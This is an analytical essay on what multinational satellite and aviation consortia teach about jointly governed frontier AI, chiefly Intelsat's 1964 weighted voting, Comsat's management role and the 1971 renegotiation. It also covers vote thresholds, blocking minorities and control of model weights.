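# What multinational consortia for satellites and aviation teach about jointly governed frontier AI

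## What a joint project has to divide among its members

In a multinational consortium, several states, or firms acting for them, jointly pay for a large technical project and share what it produces. Since the 1960s, governments have built communications satellites, airliners and fighter jets this way, mostly because few could afford to do it alone. Several writers now propose a consortium for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. If states build frontier AI together, they will have to decide how to share power over it when one of them is far stronger than the rest.

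The proposals differ over who should take part. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) models the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the satellite organisation that the United States founded with its allies in 1964. AGI is AI that can match the most capable people at almost any economically useful mental work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also describes a US-led partnership of democratic allies. Tan, Jackson and colleagues' *Airbus for AI* (2025) instead proposes that middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan form a joint company without the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

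Like frontier AI, satellites and airliners had paying customers, which CERN and the Manhattan Project, the usual comparisons in earlier writing on the subject, lacked. They also needed very large sums before the first sale, mattered to governments for reasons well beyond profit, and began with American firms or agencies in the lead. Intelsat included the United States as by far its largest member. Airbus left it out, because European governments were pooling manufacturers that could not compete individually with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Intelsat is therefore the closer guide to how a dominant state and its partners share power, while Airbus is more useful for seeing how near-equals share it and what weaker states can manage outside the dominant state's project.

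### Votes, access and control

Every consortium has to divide votes, access to the product, and control of the technology. Votes determine who makes the joint decisions. Access covers who may use the product, at what price and for which purposes, and whether anyone can revoke that use. Control of the technology covers who holds the drawings, test data and source code, who physically has the equipment, and who has design authority, which is the right to make the final technical decisions on a system and approve changes to it.

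A member can have a large share of one of these and little of another. An airline has full use of its aircraft but no say over their design. A small state may have a few votes and a reliable satellite link without ever having seen a technical drawing. A government is in an awkward position when it has a respectable share of the votes and a written promise of access, but the promise depends on the only other member that can repair, modify or rebuild the system.

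A joint project has to divide votes among its members, and usually money and work as well. Members can allocate votes by how much each one pays or how much each one uses the product, or they can give every state one vote. The choice can drive members out. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes how UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gave each country one vote although the United States paid the largest share of the budget. Countries sympathetic to the Eastern Bloc frequently outvoted it. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave unless decisions required the support of the major contributors. It did not get this change, so it left and stayed out for nearly twenty years.

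Tying votes to contributions is difficult when members contribute in kind. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, while the participating states plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on the GPUs of public computers. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation, and about 11,400 of them running continuously would provide that many hours. Any project that tied votes to contributions like these would need someone to set a price for a GPU-hour and revise it each time a better chip came out.

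Governments that spend taxpayers' money also want jobs and skills in return. A country's work share is the part of the design and production that goes to its firms. Some consortia promise geographical return, under which each country's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the country pays, so a contract can go to the second-best bidder. Work share also affects control, because a firm that builds wings for ten years gains expertise that its government can take elsewhere.

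### A share of votes and a share of power

Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes, usually in proportion to how much they pay or how much they use the system. Ordinary decisions may need only a simple majority, which is more than half the votes, but many consortia require a higher threshold, called a qualified majority, for more serious decisions. A blocking minority is a group of members who can stop a decision by refusing it.

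In a hypothetical consortium of four states, A holds 55 of the 100 votes, B 20, C 15 and D 10. Under a simple majority, A decides every proposal alone. The other three hold 45 per cent of the votes but have no voting power, because their votes never affect the outcome.

Now suppose a decision needs 70 votes. A needs 15 more. B has more than enough and C has exactly enough, but D does not, because A and D together have only 65. B and C can block a decision together but not alone, so they have equal power even though B has a third more votes. D still has no power, because its 10 votes can never turn a defeat into a win. If D pays a tenth of the costs, it gets a say in the debate but no influence on the result of the vote.

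Small changes in the threshold move these results a good deal:

| Votes needed | Whose support A needs | Who can stop A |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Nobody's | Nobody |
| 65 | Any one of B, C and D | B, C and D together |
| 70 | B or C | B and C together |
| 71 | B, or both C and D | B with either C or D |
| 81 | B, plus either C or D | B alone, or C and D together |

Raising the threshold from 70 votes to 71 takes D from having no influence to having as much as C, and raising it to 81 gives B a veto of its own, even though no member's share of the votes changes. Requiring a minimum number of members to agree has a similar effect. If a decision needs 70 votes and the agreement of three of the four members, A needs any two of the others, so D counts for as much as B. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests a rule of this kind.

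A has a veto in every row of the table, because B, C and D together cannot reach even a simple majority. Raising the threshold stops A from acting alone but still lets it block proposals, which is one reason a dominant state may accept a high threshold fairly readily. A veto protects only the existing state of affairs. B and C hurt themselves if they block a proposal to move some of the project's equipment out of A's territory. They gain something if they block a proposal to sell the product to a fifth country, provided A cannot go ahead with the sale anyway. How useful a blocking minority is therefore depends on who controls the technology while the members disagree.

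Members seldom push a matter to a vote they expect to lose. Forethought notes that members of Intelsat's first governing committee took most decisions unanimously. The division of votes still matters in such cases, because a member that knows it can be outvoted will tend to settle earlier and accept less.

### What a member could do instead

A member's outside option is what it could do if it left or never joined. The better the option, the more the member can demand. Suppose A could build the system alone, more slowly and at greater cost, while B could only buy the service from A on A's terms. B will probably accept 20 votes under a simple majority, even though they give it no power, because joining still gets it a seat in the meetings and a share of the contracts.

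Ten years later B's firms, partly thanks to those contracts, can build a system of their own that is three-quarters as good. The treaty has not changed, but B can now make a credible threat to leave, because A would lose B's money and market and gain a competitor. B will ask for more votes, a higher threshold, or more of the technical work. This is why bargains that one side made from weakness tend to be renegotiated. Intelsat's founders planned for renegotiation by making their first treaty an interim agreement that a definitive one would replace.

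In Lipscy's general theory, only some fields allow competition between institutions. Many kinds of donor can hand out development aid, so a dissatisfied member of an aid organisation can go elsewhere. Managing a financial crisis takes large funds at short notice, information about other countries' finances, and political cover for imposing unpopular conditions, which are very hard to assemble from scratch. Lipscy therefore expects institutions with rivals to adjust or to decline as members leave, and institutions without rivals to stay rigid while dissatisfied members remain.

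Japan in the 1980s makes a good test because it brought the same complaint to two institutions. In Stanford APARC's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy says that Japan ranked fifth in voting power at the International Monetary Fund in 1980, when its economy was the second largest in the world. Its officials pressed for more influence at both the Fund and the World Bank, which lends for development, and threatened to withhold money. They achieved their aims much faster at the Bank.

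So a one-sided bargain reopens only when a real alternative appears, often because of new technology. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, reached a related view by studying the history of international communications. He argued that many different arrangements would leave every state better off than having none, and that relative power mostly decides which one the states end up with. When new technologies shift that power, the arrangement changes too. Lipscy tested his own theory on Intelsat, among other bodies. Applying it to aircraft consortia is more of a stretch, since they have only a handful of members and a product to sell, but the mechanism does not depend on the number of members.

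### Weights, compute and the host state

Control of an AI model depends on its weights, the compute used to train and run it, and the state that hosts the project. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The host state is the state where a project's key assets or management are located, and its police and courts can reach those assets whatever the project's voting rules. Because weights are a computer file, a project can give each member a copy, which it could never do with a satellite, but it cannot take a copy back. If it instead keeps the weights in one place and lets members use the model over the internet, whoever runs the data centre can cut a member off, and the host state can order them to do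 so. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American government made the developer Anthropic cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models in June 2026, though it later relented. Even a member with its own copy is not fully independent, because it cannot run the model at any scale without compute, and the copy soon becomes outdated unless the member has a part in training the next model.

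### The choice of cases

Intelsat and Airbus are the obvious cases because the AI proposals rely on them, but other projects in the same two industries cover situations that they do not. Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, depended on an American launch, and that experience led to the Ariane rocket. Four European states build the Eurofighter together. The American F-35 fighter and Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, both ranked their partners and gave each rank different rights. Some of these projects did what their founders wanted, others disappointed some of their members, and one ended without an aircraft. In June 2026 the leaders of France and Germany agreed to scrap their joint fighter, a project of 100 billion euros. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026), a Reuters report, describes months of arguments between the two sides over specifications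 and control.

These consortia can't always be sorted into successes and failures. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding, and in 2001 its members turned it into a private company. It succeeded for governments that wanted worldwide telephone links, but not for those that wanted a lasting international body.

Readers can use treaties and programme records to trace how a refused launch, a disputed contract or a badly placed threshold led to the next step in these few cases, and then ask whether the same step could occur in an AI project. But the cases cannot be used to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a joint AI project would survive. They were not chosen at random, and they exclude consortia that governments discussed but never signed. They are also not independent, since France and Germany are partners in most of the European ones and carried their grievances,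 and often the same firms, from one project to the next.

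## Intelsat's 1964 agreement and its American majority

In early 1964 the United States could have built a worldwide satellite telephone system alone. No other country had developed and launched communications satellites. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), a brief for talks in Rome that February, estimated that Europe was several years from launching one on its own rockets and many years from a competing system. The United States could also raise the money. Comsat, the private company through which it took part in satellite communications, raised about 196 million dollars in its first share sale that June, according to the chronology that Comsat (1978) issued for its fifteenth anniversary. Negotiators estimated that the first global system would cost 200 million. Gilbert Carter, who handled satellites at the State Department, recalled in Seavey's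 *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that planners had wanted a share issue large enough to cover the full cost, so that the country would not depend on foreign investors.

The Americans nevertheless let other countries own 39 per cent of the system, and promised to renegotiate the terms within a few years.

### What the Americans needed from others

One reason was the contest with the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into orbit in April 1961. According to Forethought, President Kennedy asked his aides two days after that flight what could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global communications satellite system. The Americans already led in communications satellites, and Carter remembered the mood as a wish to get "some credit around the world" for the lead. Poor countries were more likely to give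 that credit to a system they could partly own than to an American company that charged them for service.

Another reason was AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. In the summer of 1960 it told the federal regulator that it planned its own satellite system. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky. The system would need fifteen or sixteen of them, and each ground station would need one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to pick up the next one as it rose, and preferably a spare. Carter, who had come to the State Department from the foreign aid agency, judged that no developing country had enough telephone traffic to justify the expense. He believed that AT&T and some European post offices were happy with this, because calls between north and south went through London and Paris. An AT&T system would have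 linked the rich countries and done little for American influence elsewhere.

The United States also depended on other governments for ground stations and radio frequencies. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and a foreign government decides who may build the one on its land. Governments allocate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations body in which each country has one vote. Until its conference in autumn 1963, the ITU had set aside frequencies only for experimental satellites. Carter said that the Americans expected a political fight at that conference because the Soviet Union controlled a fair number of votes.

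Forethought concludes that other countries put no substantial pressure on the United States to choose a joint system, and that the United States committed itself to one before consulting them. That seems right about the choice to have partners, but it is less clear that the United States freely gave them joint ownership. Several European governments had asked simply to rent circuits, and officials noted in the 1964 position paper that renting would be simpler and would "retain maximum managerial control in the United States." European interest in investing revived shortly before the Rome talks, largely because Britain indicated that it might pay. If the Europeans had not been willing to invest, they would probably have ended up as customers.

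### The 1962 Act and Comsat

Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, after a Senate filibuster of several weeks. The act committed the United States to building a global system with other countries and created Comsat as the American participant. Comsat was a profit-making company under federal regulation. The public bought half its shares and 163 telephone and telegraph companies bought the other half. Each group elected six of the fifteen directors and the President appointed three. AT&T, whose monopoly the government had wanted to prevent, became by far the largest shareholder and held about 2.9 million of the ten million shares until 1973.

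Some of the filibustering senators worried that the bill left foreign policy to a company. To end the filibuster, the administration sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk to testify that the President would decide which negotiations were important enough for diplomats to run and which Comsat could handle as ordinary business. But according to Carter, there was "no plan at all" for the international side when the Act passed, and when Britain and Canada asked in September 1962 what the Americans had in mind, some of his colleagues wanted to refuse a meeting because they had nothing to say.

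The United States soon decided to negotiate only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and expected everyone else to accept the result. Some State Department officials had favoured a forum like the United Nations, with one vote for each country. Carter and others thought it would turn into a debating society and take years to agree on anything. According to Forethought, the Americans also feared Soviet delaying tactics in the UN and knew that developing countries would oppose the weighted voting on which American control depended.

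The Soviet Union eventually agreed to talk. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, recommended holding the talks in June 1964, when the deal with the Europeans would be far enough along that Soviet participation would carry little risk.

### Why Europe negotiated together, and why it settled

Comsat wanted a separate deal with each country, as AT&T and the other carriers had always made for their cables. Philip Graham of the *Washington Post*, who chaired the group that President Kennedy appointed in October 1962 to set the company up, had taken the carriers' advice. European governments could see that negotiating separately would weaken them. Gill Carter toured Western Europe in November 1962, and he said in 1985 that his visit had helped them reach this conclusion, though he could not say he had encouraged them. The record from the time suggests that he did encourage them.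 In a Swiss diplomat's note of an evening's conversation with him in February 1963, *Entretien avec M. Gill Carter, le 2 février* (Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland, 2009), the two men agree that a single European company would be a useful partner for the Americans. Carter also accepts that it would protect the future interests of European industry, and assures the diplomat that the United States does not want a satellite monopoly.

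By 1964 the bloc was called the European Conference on Satellite Communications and had 22 member governments. Comsat tried once more to avoid negotiating with it. Chayes described the episode that March in his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. The Americans had agreed in Rome to receive a European delegation, but Comsat changed its mind, and Chayes proposed informal bilateral meetings instead on the company's behalf. The Europeans answered that they were "determined to negotiate in common." A week later Chayes told them that an American delegation would come to Europe.

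Unity also gave the Europeans some influence over what Comsat could put into the satellites. The Defense Department and Comsat were planning a shared system, with half the capacity for the American military. After a brief discussion, European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said outright that they could not join such a system. American officials had doubts too. In the US State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the President's telecommunications adviser, James O'Connell, calls the American talk of a peaceful global system hypocritical if the military took half of it. The armed forces ended up with their own satellites. The Americans wanted a system that the world would admire, and an ally that stayed out in protest could seriously damage its reputation.

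The same threat was much weaker as a way to win votes. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. Carter gave the same reason when Seavey asked him about it, saying they had no means of launching one. Europe could in principle build its own system, but not for years. Both sides knew this and expected Europe's position to improve, so the Europeans accepted unequal terms on condition that the terms were temporary.

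Comsat nearly blocked the deal after everyone had agreed to it. Richard Colino, then a government official working on satellites, gave a second-hand account in Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985). At a board meeting in June 1964, some directors wanted to delay approval until the shareholders had elected a proper board. The government flew members in on National Guard planes to make up a quorum, and the chairman, Leo Welch, told the company's president that the two of them should either get the agreements through or resign. The board approved the agreements, and they were signed on 20 August.

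### Nineteen quotas

Governments signed the main treaty, the Interim Agreement. Each government then either signed the Special Agreement, which dealt with money and contracts, or named a telephone authority or company to sign it. Britain named its Postmaster General, Japan a telephone company, and the United States Comsat. The signatories of the Special Agreement paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and cast the votes. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains both texts and an annex that lists each signatory's quota, its percentage of the costs.

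| Signatory's country | Quota (%) | Share of 200 million dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 122.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| France | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Belgium | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Spain | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Netherlands | 1.0 | 2.0 |
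| Sweden | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Denmark | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Norway | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Portugal | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ireland | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Austria | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Vatican City | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The negotiators tried to match quotas to expected use. According to the United States Delegation's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), experts forecast each country's long-distance telephone traffic for 1968, counted the part that satellites could carry, and refined the figures at a meeting in Montreal in April 1964. They could not properly allow for television and other non-telephone services, or for places that satellites would give modern links for the first time. Forethought adds that they counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, so American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

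The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* reports that, at talks in Geneva in June 1964, Soviet delegates objected that the United States had based its majority on telephone traffic and paid little regard to television. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. Basing the quotas on forecasts of use made them look neutral, but someone still had to choose which kind of use to forecast.

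The annex to the agreement gives the American quota as 61.0 per cent. Some accounts, including Forethought's, give 60.1, but the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0. The difference matters because Article XII let newcomers take up to 17 per cent of the total, with the founders' quotas shrinking in proportion. At that limit each founder would keep 83 per cent of its original quota, which would leave the United States with 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83), still a majority. Starting from 60.1, it would have had 49.9 per cent, and all the other members together could have outvoted it. The 17 per cent limit can hardly be an accident, since a limit of 19 per cent would have let the American share fall below half.

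### Who could stop what

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee ran the system. Under Article IV, a signatory with a quota of at least 1.5 per cent had its own seat, and smaller signatories could share a seat if their quotas added up to 1.5 per cent. Nine of the founders qualified alone. The combined quotas of Denmark, Norway and Sweden came to exactly 1.5 per cent, as did those of Spain and Portugal. Ireland, Austria and the Vatican had 0.6 per cent between them, so they could be represented only by joining a larger partner.

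Under Article V, each representative had as many votes as the quota or quotas it represented. The members had to try for unanimity, but if they failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough. Comsat had 61 votes, so it could carry any ordinary matter alone.

Fourteen matters required a larger vote, including the type of satellite, the main budget categories, launches, large contracts, the charge for using the system, the terms for new members, changes to the Special Agreement, and Comsat's fee as manager. On these, a proposal needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, or 73.5 in 1964. No proposal could reach that total without the United States, because the other members together had 39.

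Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so even with all three the Americans were 4 votes short and needed some from Europe. The Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could therefore block any of the fourteen matters, but only if they voted together. Britain, France or West Germany could each break the bloc by siding with the Americans, and so could Italy and Switzerland as a pair. The three big states could not block a proposal without help from smaller ones, since the remaining partners had 18.4 votes and the Americans needed only 12.5.

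For some decisions, the number of votes the United States needed beyond its own fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the Americans had insisted on including in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, together had exactly 8.5. The four countries could then approve these decisions over the objections of every European member. If any of the three disagreed, the Americans needed European votes to make up the difference. Britain, with 8.4 votes, was 0.1 short of being able to approve a decision with the Americans alone.

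The lower threshold applied only to the choice of satellite for the first global system, and to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental satellite planned for 1965. The Europeans could indefinitely block decisions on charges, new members, Comsat's fee and later generations of satellites. So the Americans made sure that nobody could stop the first system, and gave their partners more say over what came after it.

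The American say in Intelsat was less secure than it looked, because new members would weaken it. The table compares the position in 1964 with what it would have been if new members had taken up their full allowance.

| Votes | At signing | Newcomers at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
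| Needed on the fourteen matters | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Available to the United States without the European founders | 69.5 | 74.7 |

Europe could lose its power to block decisions once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, well short of 17 per cent. The Americans could then collect 12.5 extra votes from the newcomers and from Canada, Australia and Japan, provided all of them had seats and agreed. By the end of 1965 more than twenty further governments had signed or joined, among them Brazil, India and Nigeria. Each accession also reduced the American share, but the Americans had a comfortable margin and a guaranteed majority, while Europe's power to block had no such protection.

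The fourteen decisions that required the higher threshold included setting general standards for ground stations, but not approving a particular station or allotting it satellite capacity. No station could use the satellites without the Committee's approval, so on paper Comsat's 61 votes could decide who got connected and with how much capacity. The Committee was supposed to judge stations on technical grounds, and the preamble committed the members to access without discrimination. Refusing an ally's station for political reasons would also have lost the Americans the goodwill they had set up the system to win. Still, access depended more on American restraint than on the partners' votes.

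### Comsat as manager

Article VIII made Comsat the manager of the satellites, under the Committee's general policies. Comsat drew up the programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, ran the design work, compared the bids, signed the contracts in its own name and operated the system. It then voted on its own recommendations as a signatory. Colino, who joined the company in March 1965 to coordinate its positions on the Committee, told Seavey that Comsat at first mixed its roles as manager and investor in a "hodgepodge". He said it had 61 per cent of the votes, a veto on all decisions, and the manager's job.

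Comsat also took voting instructions from the American government. A memorandum in the National Archives discusses how the government should instruct it to vote on a European proposal for a regional satellite. Comsat's representative, John Johnson, wanted an instruction to vote in favour, but the official in charge leaned against it. Foreign members were therefore dealing with a private company that was also a regulated utility and an arm of American policy.

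The Special Agreement gave the other members some checks on Comsat as manager. They could inspect its accounts, and any representative could ask for the information they needed to do their job. If Comsat agreed, the Committee could also choose technicians nominated by members to help assess designs. These rights let the other members review and refuse Comsat's proposals, but they had no engineering staff of their own inside the organisation to prepare alternatives.

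The Committee's decisions were mostly unanimous, probably in part because it lacked rival proposals, Article V required it to try for unanimity, and the Americans needed some partners' votes on every large contract. Abbott Washburn, who later helped renegotiate the agreement for the United States, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Abbott Washburn* that for about six years the organisation had been "very much a creature of the United States".

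### Contracts, inventions and rockets

European governments wanted work for their electronics and aircraft firms as well as telephone service. Article X made the best equipment at the best price the first criterion for awarding contracts. The Committee and Comsat had to spread the work among members, in approximate proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. In 1964 hardly any firm outside the United States had built a communications satellite, so comparable bids were likely to be rare. Even when bids were comparable, dividing the work exactly by quota would have given American firms 61 per cent of it.

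Members had more control over large contracts than small ones, because any contract above 500,000 dollars needed the Committee's approval by the higher threshold. A united Europe could therefore have blocked a series of awards to American firms. But the sixty-day rule applied to the first global system, and a refusal would also have lost the Europeans time without getting them a European satellite.

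In April 1964, four months before the signing, Comsat placed the first contract, ordering a satellite and a backup from Hughes Aircraft, an American firm. The Special Agreement's terms on bidding and inventions did not apply to this contract because they exempted those Comsat already held. The new partners still had to pay their quotas of what Comsat had spent before they joined.

Members had free use of the inventions and data that arose directly from work under Intelsat contracts, and they could pass them to firms in their own countries. Under Article 10 of the Special Agreement, however, they could use this material only for Intelsat's own satellites and related equipment. Summaries tend to omit this restriction, and Forethought describes the arrangement as free access to all inventions, technical data and information. A French firm could study a design to bid for the next Intelsat contract,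 but the agreement gave it no right to use that design in a French satellite. If a contractor had brought in older inventions of its own, members could use those on fair terms if they needed them for the same purpose.

The clause on inventions excluded launchers and launching, and the members did not share the cost of developing rockets. They voted on the launch programme and on whose rockets to use, but in practice only the United States could supply them. The partners paid for launches without learning how to build a launcher, which later became a problem for France and Germany when they had a satellite of their own to launch.

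### The choice of orbit

The most important technical decision of the early years was where to put the satellites. Intelsat could choose between AT&T's medium-altitude fleet and satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, which circle the Earth once a day and so appear to stay still. Three satellites at that height can cover most of the inhabited world, and a ground station can keep its antenna pointed at one spot. AT&T objected that the signal would take about a quarter of a second to go up and down, spoiling conversation. Carter recalled that AT&T had persuaded most of the European telephone administrations of this.

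Comsat commissioned studies from several large American companies, and Colino remembered that all of them also advised against the high orbit, recommending low or medium altitude instead. Comsat tried the high orbit anyway, as an experiment that might turn into a working service, using the satellite it had ordered from Hughes, later named Early Bird. The satellite was launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel. It worked well enough that the high orbit became the basis of the system.

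The role of the armed forces in this decision is less clear than Forethought suggests. It lists the Defense Department among the supporters of the high orbit, because that orbit allowed simple, portable ground stations. But in a May 1964 letter to President Johnson, included in the US State Department documents, Congressman Chet Holifield refers to the Pentagon's plans for a medium-altitude system and warns that the military specifications would not be met if Comsat chose the high orbit. By that summer, at least, the Pentagon was not pushing for the system that Intelsat adopted.

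The other members had little say in the initial choice. Comsat had ordered Early Bird before they signed, and Article I of the treaty already referred to a satellite in the same orbit for 1965. The type of satellite for the global system was still undecided, but after sixty days the United States could push that decision through with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan. The result was good for countries that could afford one antenna but not three, which were the countries the Americans wanted to win over. It was less good for the European post offices that had profited from routing other countries' calls. Intelsat covered all continents in 1969, about two years after the treaty's target.

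### The promise to renegotiate

In February 1964, the officials preparing the American position wrote that their country's bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system", while it had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. They expected the Europeans to ask for assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the temporary one.

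In return for its majority, the United States accepted Article IX, which required the Committee to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the global system's start, and no later than 1 January 1969. The report had to reflect all shades of opinion and consider a permanent international organisation with its own staff and a general conference, which would have ended Comsat's existing role. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the governments undertook to seek an agreement that could take effect by 1 January 1970. Whatever its form, the permanent body had to be open to every member of the ITU, protect existing investments, and let all parties contribute to general policy.

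Article IX set a firm date for the talks but included only a hope for their result, and it did not cover votes, Comsat's future or work for European firms. A member could leave on three months' notice, but it had to pay its debts and its share of the contracts already signed, and Article XI gave it no right to recover what it had put in. Under Article XV the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so Comsat remained manager and kept its 61 votes, less any that went to new members, for as long as the conference failed to agree.

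## Intelsat from the 1971 agreement to the 2001 sale

The conference the Americans had promised in 1964 opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. President Nixon expected his delegation to finish by the end of that year, but the delegates took 27 months to agree on a text. It came into force on 12 February 1973, three years after the interim agreement's target date. Until then, Comsat stayed in charge of the satellites.

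The delay did not hurt the Americans, so the other members had little to bargain with beyond the promise itself, a growing membership, and the possibility that some of them would one day build their own satellites.

### What each side asked for

The American delegation wanted Intelsat to remain a joint venture with no legal existence apart from its members. Its paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that Comsat had been signing contracts effectively on the members' behalf and could continue to do so.

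The Americans were ready to add an assembly, provided it had little power. The telecommunications adviser James O'Connell explained why in a memorandum in the National Archives' *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968). He compared the assembly to the shareholders' meeting of a large company, which would give small members "some sense of participation". But he did not want governments to attend in place of the telephone authorities that held the shares. He warned that an assembly of governments might not weight votes by use of the satellites, and could then harm the largest users, particularly the United States.

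Other founders wanted a proper international organisation. The Swiss delegate noted in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) that Intelsat had 67 members, but that about half the countries in the ITU had felt unable to join on the existing terms. Canada asked for an assembly of governments, a small governing body, and a management staff belonging to the organisation. According to the Swiss delegate, the Interim Committee had already unanimously recommended three such bodies, so Comsat must have agreed to them. The harder questions were how the votes would count and who would manage the satellites.

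The conference's *List of Documents* (1969) lists joint proposals from Canada, West Germany and India on both questions. In 1964 Canada had been one of the three countries whose votes could help the Americans overrule Europe. Now it was working with West Germany, a European founder, and India, a large developing country, on a plan to make the management international.

France wanted room for regional systems. O'Connell's office understood the French plan as separate systems for the Americas, for Europe and Africa, and for Asia, with Intelsat merely coordinating them. It believed that France hoped to dominate the system for Europe and Africa and would leave Asia to the Soviet Union. This reading of French motives shows what the Americans feared. The Soviet Union was planning its own organisation, Intersputnik, and a satellite over the Indian Ocean could reach South-East Asia and East Africa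 as well as about 90 per cent of the Soviet population.

Some developing countries sided with the United States in this argument. Malaysia's delegate said that regional systems would take "the rich and profitable streams of traffic" from the global one and leave poor nations to carry its costs. He asked the conference to reject them in any form.

Small countries also wanted more than a token share. According to a U.S. government paper, since early 1966 the Interim Committee had given each small new member a 0.05 per cent share, whatever its expected traffic, because these countries kept asking for it. The Americans proposed that figure as the minimum.

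### The compromise

Abbott Washburn led the American delegation from December 1969 and soon also chaired the whole conference. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn says that the breakthrough came in the spring of 1970, when the Japanese and Australian delegations put together a package of solutions to several disputes. A "mini-package" settled the rest in May 1971.

Japan and Australia were well placed to do this. Both had been American counterweights to Europe in 1964, so the Americans could hardly dismiss their proposal as a European takeover attempt. Washburn, by contrast, considered France one of the most difficult delegations throughout.

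The final bargain gave each side part of what it wanted. Intelsat became a legal entity that owned its satellites, but Comsat remained its technical manager for six more years. Members could build regional systems but had to consult the others first. The United States accepted a limit on its votes, and the headquarters stayed in Washington.

The Americans' reasons for agreeing are not obvious, since the interim agreement would have continued if the talks had failed, and Europe still had no launcher for a communications satellite. O'Connell's memorandum had identified launches as the one area where the United States could protect Intelsat against regional systems.

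According to Washburn, Comsat's managers accepted that an organisation with so many members had to change, and they knew that the American share would shrink anyway because traffic elsewhere was growing faster. He thought that the chairman, James McCormick, took the outcome almost as a personal defeat, though. The Americans lost little by giving up a majority that was going to disappear, and refusing would have damaged the aim that had led them to set up a joint system. A Soviet rival would have found it easier to recruit members if Intelsat had remained visibly an American company's business.

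The treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the members of the interim agreement, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. It would have lapsed eighteen months after opening for signature, but it came into force eight days before that deadline.

### One vote each, except where it mattered most

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) divides power among three bodies of members. The Assembly of Parties met every two years, and each government had one vote. Substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Assembly could only make recommendations on general policy, but its firmer powers included approving amendments, expelling members, and confirming the appointment of the chief executive.

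The Meeting of Signatories consisted of the telephone authorities and companies that held the shares, also with one vote each. It met every year and made general rules on ground stations, the allotment of satellite capacity, and charges, but only on the recommendation of the third body, the Board of Governors.

The Board ran the system. It adopted plans and budgets, approved contracts and set charges, and its members' votes were weighted by use of the system. Under Article VI, neither of the other bodies could interfere with these powers. Governments got the assembly that O'Connell had feared, but not control over the organisation's spending.

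The new Operating Agreement, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), replaced quotas with investment shares, which still determined how much of the costs each signatory bore and how many votes it had. The 1964 quotas were based on traffic forecasts, but the new shares were based on measured use. On 1 March each year, Intelsat calculated each signatory's share from the charges it had paid for using the satellites over the previous six months. Signatories whose shares had risen then paid those whose shares had fallen, through Intelsat. For instance, if the net assets were 300 million dollars, a signatory whose share rose from 2 to 3 per cent would pay 3 million.

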